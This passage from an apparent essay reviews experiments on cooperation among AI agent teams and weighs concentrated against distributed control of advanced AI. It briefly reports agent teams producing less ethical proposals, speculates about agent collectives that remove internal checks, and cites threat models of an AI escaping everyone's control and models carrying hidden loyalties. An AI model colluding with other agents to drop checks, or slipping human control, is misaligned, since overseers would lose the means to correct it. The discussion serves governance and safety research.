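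With teams, the cooperation rate rose from 22% to 32% among agents running on Qwen3 and from 21% to 43% among those running on Phi4. Most of the increase came from matches between teammates. A third model, Cogito, cooperated about half the time with or without teams and seemed to understand the game less well.

This fits the biological pattern, but the agents' instructions may explain much of it. Tonini and Galke told agents in teams to seek the highest score for their group as well as for themselves. Two teammates earned six points between them if both cooperated, five if only one did, and two if neither did. An agent trying to raise its team's score would therefore cooperate with teammates even without a rival. A better test would give a team the same shared goal with and without a rival.

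The link between competition among AI developers and unity within their collectives is still mostly conjecture. None of these studies measured whether a developer under more competitive pressure builds more united collectives or removes more internal checks, but there are some reasons to expect such a link. Epoch AI thinks developers will train agents to work together because this improves their performance. In the consultancy experiments with Claude Opus 4.1, teams wrote more profitable and less ethical proposals than single agents did. If clients choose a consultancy by its profits, competition would favour those teams.

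Competition could also reward internal checks. A company that has lost money to forged invoices may pay more for a payments team with an independent approver. Critch mentions research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards. But buyers have less reason to pay for checks that mainly protect others. The same company might choose a team without an approver if the approver would mainly make the company pay small suppliers on time.

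### One project or several?

Recent debate about who should control advanced AI raises many of the same points. The best argument for concentrating control is that only a single authority can end the competition. Bostrom thought a singleton could prevent dangerous arms races, which separate powers might be unable to stop. A developer with no rivals could also test a system for as long as it needed and keep an internal check without falling behind.

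*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines a plan for the US government to race ahead and take control of AI development worldwide. The government would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep advanced AI away from terrorists and avoid building a misaligned system in its hurry. Some of these tasks look so hard that attempting the plan might be unacceptably dangerous.

The best argument for distributed control is that nobody could correct a single project that failed or abused its position. An AI powerful enough to dominate other countries would also give whoever controlled it enormous power at home, which courts and elections might not be able to restrain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that China wouldn't stand by while the United States tried to gain a monopoly. It proposes a "Multipolar Strategy" based on the Cold War policies of deterrence, nonproliferation and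 containment. This keeps more than one power in place, but only a few, since nonproliferation means denying dangerous capabilities to everyone else.

Plurality can also be dangerous if the powers race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country that races may lose to its rival, start a war, or build an AI that escapes everyone's control. That last risk makes this different from earlier arms races, because an AI could win instead of either country. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to avoid provoking it.

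Several powers might also agree not to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence if they believe that losing control would be bad enough. Suppose a country could win unopposed, values victory at 10, and faces a 10% chance of catastrophe if it races. It should still hold back if it puts the cost of catastrophe above 90, because the expected loss would then exceed the expected gain. Countries that want a moratorium would still need a way to check that the others are keeping to it.

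Under an enforceable limit on racing, several powers would remain separate but cooperate to restrain one dangerous activity. This arrangement resembles a cartel, since competitors agree to hold back, but here outsiders benefit. It would avoid some of the dangers of both a monopoly and unrestrained rivalry.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widely spread control is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can challenge decisions and hold those in power to account. *How to make the future better* suggests that governments buy military AI from several providers and have several branches oversee its use. With several providers, a fault or hidden loyalty in one company's model would be less likely to affect every weapon. Oversight by several branches would make it harder for a president or a general to misuse the weapons that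 work.
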